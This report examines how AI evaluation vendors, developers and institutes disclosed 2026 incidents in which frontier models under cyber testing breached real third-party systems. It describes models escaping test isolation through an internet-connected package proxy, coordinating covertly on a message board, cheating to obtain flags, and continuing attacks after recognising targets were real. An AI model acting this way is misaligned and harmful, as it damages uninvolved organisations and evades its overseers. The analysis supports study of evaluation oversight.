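# Commercial incentives and the reporting of failures by AI evaluation vendors

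## What outside evaluators do and how they can fail

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers test these models before release for abilities that could cause serious harm. These tests are called evaluations. The evaluator gives the model a task, such as breaking into a computer network or planning laboratory work with a dangerous virus, and scores the result. Developers run many evaluations with their own staff, and they also bring in outside companies that sell tests, non-profit research groups and state-funded institutes.

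In the summer of 2026, models being tested in several cybersecurity evaluations reached the open internet and acted on the systems of people and organisations that had no part in the exercise. Evaluators publicly disclosed some of these failures, and the developers that had hired them disclosed others. An evaluator that earns its income by selling tests may lose customers when it admits a mistake, so it may have a reason to admit less than a non-profit or a government body would.

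### What an evaluation measures

Early evaluations treated a model as a chatbot, with an evaluator typing questions and someone marking the answers. Current models use tools and work through tasks with many steps. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the outcome therefore depends heavily on the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. Results also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) the model is allowed to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million on a simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. A score therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and the people who build that setup can make mistakes.

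Most of the cyber incidents of 2026 arose in capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, the evaluator invents a scenario, hides secret information (the flag) on another machine in a simulated network (a cyber range), and tells the model to break in and fetch it. The instructions usually don't specify a method.

Evaluators often run these exercises with some of the model's safeguards off. A released model comes with classifiers, filters that monitor its inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. If they were left on, the test would partly measure the filters. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said it left them out because it wants to know what the underlying model can do.

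Internet access is harder to justify, though evaluators have reasons for allowing it. In the test described in its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately enabled access because a capable human attacker would have it. Irregular, which sells security evaluations to AI developers, argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some scenarios are unrealistic without it. But evaluators have little room for error when a model is good at hacking, has been told to attack, runs without filters and can reach the internet.

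Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should now isolate the test environment from the internet by default, allow access only when a test needs it, and check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as factual claims ("You do not have internet access"). In the July incidents, the factual claim was false, and the models treated real systems as part of the simulation.

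### How a commissioned test runs

Developers use outside evaluators for several reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, listed three in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): an outsider can check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions, approach the same question with different methods, or supply knowledge the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity. Anthropic also wants more varied test environments than it could build alone. The Forum judged in 2025 that few outside organisations could do this work rigorously and securely.

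OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how an outside evaluation works. OpenAI and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator will do, and the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. Evaluators usually test the model, but for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked them to review its own methods instead, because few organisations outside the major developers could have run such large experiments. OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators compensation, in money or in subsidised use of its models, though some decline it. Payment never depends on the result. This rule stops a developer from buying a good score, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the developer.

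The evaluator then gets access to the model, which may at first be a checkpoint (a version saved during development) and later the candidate for release. Some evaluators receive versions with fewer safeguards, or can read the model's written reasoning.

Irregular said that before a release it runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison, typically within 48 to 72 hours. It acknowledged that manual review alone is not enough to check the logs. Ordinary security software is of limited help, because a model carrying out a hacking test as instructed looks like an attacker.

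Afterwards the evaluator writes up its findings, and OpenAI reviews and approves any publication for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some evaluators publish a full report of their own. OpenAI also summarizes the evaluator's work in the system card, the document it releases with the model, "where possible and relevant", as it told the Future of Life Institute for *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Someone who reads only the system card therefore gets the client's summary of what the evaluator found about the model. No step in the process OpenAI described produces a public account of how well the evaluator did its job. After tests by two outside partners went wrong, OpenAI (2026) promised in August to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes".

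### Who pays and who controls publication

An evaluation vendor earns its income by selling tests, test environments or related services. Irregular, for example, sells to the developers whose models it tests. Under terms like OpenAI's, a customer can withhold approval for what the vendor wants to publish.

Non-profits depend on developers in a different way. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies what AI agents can do and whether people can keep control of them, gets its income mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies. Its control over publication has varied by project. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. For a 2026 study of internal models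 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on developers' fees. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of such bodies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) traces the network back to November 2024. A government institute can also publish under its own name, as AISI did after its failed test. But AISI can switch off a developer's filters only because it is what it calls a "trusted testing partner", so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

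The developer pays its own team to test its product and decides what to publish. Internal evaluations also fail. In July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations exploited software flaws, gained internet access and entered third-party systems. A developer that reports such a failure risks its reputation just as a vendor does, so its reporting is an imperfect guide to how candid an evaluator without commercial worries would be.

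A newer arrangement blurs these distinctions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that promise.

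### Containment, measurement and security failures

In a containment failure, a model acts on real systems or people outside the test's intended limits. For example, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations from one of Irregular's test environments, which neither company had noticed was connected to the internet. A model can do this without escaping from anything. AISI had deliberately left internet access on in its test, which failed because of what the agents did online. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a human maintainer to approve it.

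A measurement failure is an error that makes a published result wrong or misleading. METR publishes estimates of models' time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

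Evaluators catch many errors through ordinary quality control. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the raw successes implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's playbook lists other hazards reviewers must look for: answers that were already in the training data, unsolvable tasks, refusals, and deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises the test.

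A security failure exposes an evaluator's own systems, credentials or confidential data to outsiders, for example if a thief copies an evaluator's key to an unreleased model. Irregular relied on this distinction in its August statement, where it reported no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems or a leak of customer data.

These kinds of failure hurt different people. A security failure is likely to hurt the client, who has a contract and can demand answers. A containment failure can hurt people with no connection to the evaluator, and a measurement failure misleads anyone who relied on the number. An evaluator thinking only of its customers would have more reason to be frank about security failures than about the other two kinds.

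### Who could be told

An evaluator that has failed can tell its client, the affected third party, a regulator or the public, and being candid with one of them is little evidence that it has been candid with the others. The client needs to know whether its results are still valid and whether its model has done damage. The affected third party needs enough technical detail to repair its systems, and may have no other way of learning about the incident. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A regulator can compare incidents across companies. The public, including the evaluator's other customers, needs enough information to judge how far to trust the evaluator.

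These audiences may also learn of an incident at different times. AISI detected its incident on 28 July 2026, told OpenAI on 3 August, and went public the next day. By then it had already notified GitHub, the code-hosting platform its agents had misused. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar treated disclosure to government bodies, affected parties and the public as separate matters.

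### What would count as understating

The most obvious way to understate a failure is not to tell someone who ought to know. Delay is a weaker version and harder to judge, since an evaluator may be giving a victim time to fix the vulnerability first. Irregular explained that it had withheld its account until the relevant customers had made their own statements. A confidentiality clause could also prevent an evaluator from disclosing a failure it would rather report.

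An undercount can be an honest mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, and disclosed it. Irregular, by contrast, gave no count. It said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but readers can't estimate a total from that rate without knowing how many simulations it ran. Security experts quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* complained that the company had left key questions unanswered.

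An evaluator can also be vague about the cause of a failure. "Misconfiguration" may be accurate but leave out who set up the system, who should have checked it and why the check failed. An evaluator can also mislead through emphasis even when every sentence is true, for example by devoting a page to its new safeguards and one line to the people its test harmed.

Income from selling evaluations may give a vendor a reason to tell any of these audiences less than it knows about its own failures, but showing that vendors did so, and for commercial reasons, requires different evidence. A vendor that fears losing a client by admitting a failure may disclose it anyway, because it is more afraid that the client will discover it independently. A vendor may also say little because of legal advice, a contract or an unfinished investigation. Showing that a vendor understated a failure requires knowing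 what it had found out, when, and what it was free to say. Attributing this to the business model also requires a comparison with evaluators that had similar failures but nothing to sell.

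## What two vendors and their customers disclosed in 2026

Irregular's failures are unusually well documented, because four of its customers made statements about tests it had built. Readers can check much of what Irregular published against accounts it didn't write. The record on Trajectory Labs, the second vendor, is much thinner. In October, agents in one of its evaluations probed a research group's website, and the group published the report.

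### Anthropic's review and the first three announcements

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one of its own test environments and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic started searching its records for similar incidents. It had 141,006 evaluation runs, each a single attempt by a model at one task, in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's environments.

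On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It reached only two of them before it published its findings on 30 July.

Irregular then seems to have checked its work for other customers, since it notified OpenAI on 29 July of an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August, in the same post as its account of the failed test at AISI. Its models had been working on a capture-the-flag exercise and believed they had no internet access, because their instructions said so. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating it. OpenAI didn't name the model, date the incident or give a number of runs. The post is a weaker check on the vendor than Anthropic's,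 because OpenAI relied partly on Irregular's investigation, while Anthropic read its transcripts itself.

Meta followed on 5 August, when a spokesperson confirmed to the press that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CNN's report of the confirmation, which Willison quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

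The three customers described the fault differently. Meta attributed it to the vendor. OpenAI described a misconfigured testing environment without saying who had misconfigured it. Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic also listed precautions that one or both companies had neglected, such as checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs while it ran.

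None of them explained in any detail how the connection came to be open. Anthropic's account is a little puzzling because it refers to a misunderstanding, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas about how the environment worked, but Anthropic also said that neither knew the machines were online.

### What the models did

Anthropic gave the fullest description. In the incident with the most runs, Irregular had invented a target company that happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and getting into a database that held several hundred rows of live data.

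A second model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real.

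In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic said the same partner had built that evaluation too. This brought the total to seven runs and meant that the earliest known incident happened about six months before anyone noticed the open connection. Anthropic then greatly widened its search, to some 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else of similar severity.

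Anthropic's later assessment also changed its description of incidents it had already reported. In July the company had written that Opus 4.7 obtained access to a database. The assessment added that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July it had also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the field's word for whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic now identified two kinds of misalignment: the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

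Anthropic said it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. That is plausible, and the company published the correction. But its first account, the most detailed any customer gave, understated the number of incidents, left out some of the damage and described its own models too favorably. An incomplete account from Irregular two weeks later is therefore weak evidence of concealment, unless Irregular already had the missing facts.

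### Irregular's answers on 7 August

Before Irregular published anything of its own, a reporter for The Record asked the company whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". Irregular did not answer a follow-up question about whether it was looking for additional incidents.

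The spokesperson said that the three known cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that there were "no current open issues". Martin asked what the second phrase meant. It could mean that Irregular had closed every faulty connection, or that it knew of no undisclosed incidents. The company declined to say which. A customer deciding whether to run another test would need to know whether the connections were closed, while an unidentified victim would want to know whether there were more incidents.

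Irregular also insisted that this had been neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action", in a statement that Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) carried too. (A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that may misbehave.) Martin thought this was at odds with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 going to "extensive lengths" to publish its package. The two are compatible because a model can be persistent without being sophisticated, though the difference would matter little to the owner of a machine that ran the package. Anthropic had itself written that its models used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had said much the same about its case.

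### Irregular's post beside its customers' accounts

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. The account focused on the evaluation with the shared name, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. The instructions gave the model the target's name and the internal addresses of the simulated version. In most runs the model went to those addresses, but in what Irregular called a handful of cases it went to the real domain, usually late in the exercise and often after hundreds of steps. In one case a model also went to another site with a similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

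Irregular said it normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website. Here it had missed an obscure domain.

Irregular's most serious disagreement with a customer is over whether the incidents all came from this evaluation. Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the customers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

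Reading "issue" generously does not easily reconcile the two. If Irregular meant the shared name, that did come from one scenario, and it explains OpenAI's case and the four runs of Opus 4.7, but Anthropic reported no shared name in the cases of the malicious package or the 9,000 scanned targets. If Irregular meant the open internet connection, that fits all of Anthropic's incidents but was not confined to one scenario. Irregular did link to Anthropic's report and say it would mainly discuss the first incident there, so it wasn't hiding the others from anyone who followed the link. But someone who read only Irregular's summary would have gotten the wrong idea of how far the problem extended.

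Irregular wrote that "as part of our review, we identified" the interactions, but according to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic found it. Irregular's claim is partly defensible because it notified OpenAI, and OpenAI credited its testing partners with identifying the incidents. Irregular therefore probably found some cases itself after Anthropic told it what to look for. Further down, it also mentioned working with a customer on the issue, but it did not say that the customer had found the fault first or that the fault had gone unnoticed since at least April. A prospective customer would want to know both facts because they bear on whether the vendor can detect its own mistakes.

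Irregular was also vague about who opened the connection, writing that internet access "was unintentionally made available". Anthropic and OpenAI both understood these tests to be offline. Irregular's argument that realistic tests sometimes need internet access may be right, but it applies only to deliberate access.

In an omission that favoured its customer, Irregular did not mention that Anthropic's prompt had told Claude there was no internet access and had set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic itself acknowledged both points, which probably made the incidents worse, and later changed its guidance for testers on each. Irregular could have used this in its own defence, but it wrote instead about creating a clearer process for agreeing the setup with customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings". A vendor thinking about its next contract might well choose such tactful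 wording, but so might one that simply didn't want a public argument during a joint investigation.

Irregular's comments about the models were also lenient towards its customers. It wrote that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model, because the website was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. That may be true of the models' capabilities, but Anthropic's evidence from the evaluation Irregular chose to discuss suggests that Opus 4.7's behaviour was notable. Irregular said that the models mistook the real domain for part of the challenge. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, however, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning and kept going. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. These details were already public when Irregular wrote its comments.

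Because Irregular named no models, others had to work out which model was involved in each incident. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* attributed the shared-name case to Mythos, although Anthropic had attributed it to Opus 4.7. It also listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, although OpenAI had named that model only in connection with AISI. A list of models, dates and runs would have prevented the confusion, but Irregular may have needed its customers' permission to publish one.

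Irregular cited its incident rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations to explain why the incidents were hard to spot in logs full of simulated attacks. The rate is consistent with Anthropic's first count of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, though Anthropic did not say how many of those runs had used Irregular's environments. The rate is less reassuring as a measure of harm, because a vendor that ran 5,000 simulations for each of ten model releases could have four incidents and still stay below it.

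### What the critics got right and wrong

The Record collected objections from three security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said the post had "a lot of marketing spin" and was not what he considered a technical report. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called it embarrassing and "full of excuses". Irregular had complained that existing tools are bad at monitoring evaluation logs. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the consultancy TrustedSec, thought a testing company should have solved that problem before selling its services.

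Woodward argued most convincingly that a shared root cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Each intrusion had its own victim, and a company whose server ran the malicious package isn't helped by learning that an attack on a website elsewhere had the same cause. Anthropic's list of separate scenarios supports his argument.

Woodward was less persuasive when he accused Irregular of contradicting itself. Irregular had called the disclosures one issue and later linked internet access to many incidents at multiple organisations. "Both cannot be true," Woodward said. The two statements are compatible if the second included failures outside Irregular, such as one at AISI. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) described another, in which a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got out through an overly permissive list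 of allowed destinations. EDRM warned against treating the summer's disclosures as one repeated failure, because the controls had failed in different ways.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular had explained the shared name in three ways. It referred to human oversight, said the domain was not widely known, and mentioned among its lessons that new domains are constantly appearing. The first two are compatible, since a person can overlook an obscure website. The third matters because Irregular proposed to recheck its invented names before each run, which would catch a domain that somebody registered after Irregular had designed the test. If the domain already existed, the original check failed, and repeating it might fail again. Irregular didn't say when the domain first appeared.

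Woodward accepted that Irregular's reassurance to customers about their systems and data was probably true as intended, but he thought its placement could mislead because the victims were not customers. Irregular went on to describe how models took credentials from the real website and reached the site's production database, but it left out the package that ran on 15 machines.

The Record wrongly reported that Irregular had not said whether affected third parties had been notified. Irregular had said twice that they had been, but not who had contacted them or when. Anthropic contacted those affected in its case on the same day that it told Irregular about the problem. OpenAI said that the affected parties had been told, but not by whom.

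The article was too harsh in saying that the post contained nothing beyond earlier disclosures. Irregular described the design of the evaluation, the failed name check, the stage at which runs went wrong and the approximate rate, and the customers had published little of that. The Record also saw a possible contradiction in calling manual review insufficient while promising more of it, but the two are consistent, because Irregular had written that manual review was insufficient "though still necessary".

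Woodward's broadest charge was that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the post. He was right about the promised safeguards, since Irregular gave no dates for them, named no one in charge of them and offered no test that an outsider could use to confirm they worked. Readers could check some of Irregular's claims about the past, but only because Anthropic had published enough to check them against. They had very little to compare for OpenAI's and Meta's incidents, whose details came from a short post and a press statement. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had told any regulator.

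### Google's disclosure in September

Irregular said it timed its publication to defer to its customers' own disclosure processes, which was a respectable reason. A tester that announced its customers' incidents before those customers were ready would soon have trouble finding work, and might also expose a victim that was still repairing its systems.

On 18 September, five weeks after the post, Google became the fourth customer to report a breach. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Google's Gemini model broke into three company systems in May during cybersecurity testing. Irregular confirmed that all four customers' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

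On 14 August, by its own later account, Irregular knew of an affected customer that had not yet spoken publicly. Yet in the summary at the top of its post, it claimed to have waited for "all relevant customers". Further down, it said the timing allowed it and "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second wording was accurate, and the first, on its natural reading, was wrong. Perhaps Irregular meant only the customers whose incidents were already public, or perhaps Google had not yet established what its model had done. A confidentiality clause might have forbidden any mention of Google, but Irregular could have complied with it without writing "all".

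The September statement also casts Irregular's refusal on 7 August in a different light. When asked whether the three named companies were the only customers affected, Irregular had declined to say, citing its continuing investigation. If it had told Google in late July, it already knew that they were not. It is normal for a vendor not to name a customer, and Irregular never denied that there were others. Still, the investigation was not its whole reason for declining, and the public did not learn of a fourth developer for another six weeks. Google could have disclosed this sooner, because it controlled its own announcement.

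Constantin argued that the summer's events look different once they are traced to one supplier. If four developers had lost control of four models, that would be evidence about the models, but one faulty test environment is a problem of supplier management. This argument is fair for the open connection, and it supports Irregular's insistence on a common cause. But Constantin's account conflicts with Anthropic's on two points. Constantin dated the incidents to May, while the ones involving Anthropic began in January. According to the article's headline, Irregular informed all four developers, but Anthropic had found its own incidents and informed Irregular.

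The damage in Google's case seems to have been limited. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) reported that the models realised they were breaching a real website and stopped of their own accord. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped in a similar case. To test whether it would stop reliably, Anthropic's researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript, and it continued the attack in most reruns. The researchers concluded that the original stop may have been luck, so Google's single good outcome is weak evidence of what Gemini would do next time.

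### What Irregular said afterwards

Irregular's co-founder and chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, was more direct in interviews than the company had been in its post. In *We still have a lot to improve*, an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, he acknowledged that Irregular still had much to put right after investigating the incidents and their effects. He said the company was turning from understanding the incidents to helping the industry prepare for stronger models.

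Shortly before Google's disclosure, Nevo told Globes that the analysis was finished. He said Irregular had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had grown stronger, because customers wanted it to lead joint research on what to do next. Nobody outside the company can verify that the relationships grew stronger, but in August OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were continuing to work with Irregular while they investigated, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Anthropic had paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents, and by the end of August it had resumed them under stricter rules for everyone who ran them.

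Nevo's remark about the analysis does not fulfill the promise Irregular made in August, when it said that its audit was still under way and that it would share further findings "where relevant". Irregular has since confirmed Google's involvement, but it has said nothing in these statements about Anthropic's January incident, so it remains unclear whether its review of its own logs had caught that case.

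Irregular also promised a white paper. OpenAI mentioned it on 4 August, Irregular's spokesperson repeated the plan three days later, and the post of 14 August gave its subject as best practice for running cyber evaluations safely, including when to allow internet access. Irregular gave no publication date. Calcalist reported that Irregular had meanwhile published a separate position paper on the uneven abilities of current models. CyberScoop expected the white paper to break down the incidents as well, but Irregular had committed itself only to the guidance on future testing. The white paper could therefore appear without the total that reporters had been asking for since 7 August.

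METR's investigation may produce more information. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let its staff share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. However, the agreement covers Anthropic's incidents, not what happened in Irregular's tests of other developers' models.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In October, agents from another outside evaluation, run by Trajectory Labs, reached the real website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Trajectory Labs is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents did not gain access to any private data.

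Epoch described this as an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave, whereas Irregular's exercises measured how well a model could hack when told to. At the end of August, Anthropic had issued rules to outside testers that made isolation from the internet the default, but it wrote them for cyber evaluations of models with reduced safeguards. An evaluator running another kind of test might not have considered it dangerous, and might not have been bound by those rules even if it worked for Anthropic.

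By early December, no public statement had come to light from Trajectory Labs or from a developer whose model it was testing. The public knows about the events because the target, Epoch, published them. Disclosure by the target is a third route, alongside disclosure by the vendor and by the customer, but the public can seldom rely on it. Epoch studies AI and routinely publishes its research. At least two of the victims of Irregular's tests had noticed nothing, and the developers' accounts have not named any of the victims.

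Trajectory Labs' silence is difficult to interpret. It may have alerted Epoch, helped with the report and seen no need for a second one, or it may have left the target to explain what happened. An agreement with a developer could also have kept it from commenting. Irregular made dated statements that can be compared with what it later acknowledged, but Trajectory Labs has so far issued no statement of its own.

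## How a developer, a government institute and a non-profit reported their own failures

OpenAI, AISI and METR each reported failures of their own in 2026. None of them earns its income by selling evaluations, so their reports give some idea of how open an evaluator is when it has no testing contracts to lose. But they had other interests to protect, since OpenAI sells models, and AISI and METR need developers to give them access.

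### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Over the weekend of 11 July, an automated intruder got into the systems that run Hugging Face's public service. The language models that the company uses to sort through its security alarms flagged the break-in. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had removed the intruder, informed law enforcement and logged more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

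OpenAI did not at first connect the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July its monitoring raised an alarm about a break-in at OpenAI itself, in which agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison wrote in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange led OpenAI to realise that the two breaches were the same incident.

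OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, one day later. It had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The quick announcement is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a failure that nobody else knew about.

In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Both statements are true. OpenAI had caught a later intrusion into its own network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but many readers would have concluded that it had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

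The models had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran it without the filters it applies to released models, on machines with no direct internet access. The machines could still reach Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages from outside. Agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them send requests to the open internet, and they also used it to leave notes for agents working on other tasks. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. By the end, they had run their own code on 41 production workers (the programs that process users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

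### What OpenAI added between July and August

OpenAI revised this account several times. On 28 July it said that the unnamed "pre-release model" in its first post was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. Its staff described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI gave the fullest version on 26 August, in the technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

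The August documents changed the story most by showing how much OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand. The July post described a single evaluation in "a highly isolated environment" that the models had struggled to get out of. But agents had been getting out since May, while OpenAI was still training some of the models. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as both a message board and a route through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

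A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with some of its security holes closed. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company had missed the signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI put it more softly, saying that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that the leaders handling the July outage hadn't grasped the significance of the message board. That may well be true, but people inside the company had come across the board at least twice by then. The most important question about OpenAI's conduct is probably why the information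 didn't reach those leaders, which the company said in August it was still reviewing.

The technical report also disclosed that on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents in an unrelated research project had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that the two events were connected. Still, if OpenAI learned of this in May, it had good reason to pause and investigate.

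OpenAI's explanation of the models' motives also changed. In July it said they had broken in to get the answers to the test. According to the August summary, most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they believed the automated grader would also check how they had found the flags, and they wanted to learn how to satisfy it. The grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to study the models' behaviour, agreed that learning about the grader was the main motive. But the technical report, which OpenAI published on the same day as the summary, still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

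OpenAI accepted considerable responsibility for the design of the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators had suspected that some were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board.

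It was less convincing when it called the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its own analysis found that two of the behaviours involved, probing the surrounding infrastructure and sharing data with other agents without permission, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The summary's description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world fits those findings better.

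Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't published the prompt it gave the agents. This omission matters because prompt wording probably made Anthropic's incidents worse. Forlini also pointed out that the technical report had no code snippets and left out the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat, whereas Hugging Face's post-mortem of 29 July had included code and evidence from its systems. The technical report did quote one message, in which an agent asked for a missing file, and the summary quoted several more.

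By the time OpenAI published its report, it was also under legal pressure. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general had written in August to ask for more detail, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena two days before publication. OpenAI had already promised further findings on 21 July and arranged the outside review by 29 July, so the letter can't be why it produced a report, but it may have affected how much OpenAI included.

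The admissions about May are better evidence of candour than the July announcement, because Hugging Face could never have discovered what happened in May. But the public has only OpenAI's word for what its staff saw then and what they did about it. METR (2026) said that OpenAI had limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July and had left its own investigation process out of scope.

### AISI's report on its own agents

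AISI published seven days after its alarm. As far as anyone has reported, no outsider had linked the attack to the institute, so it gave up more by coming forward than OpenAI did in July.

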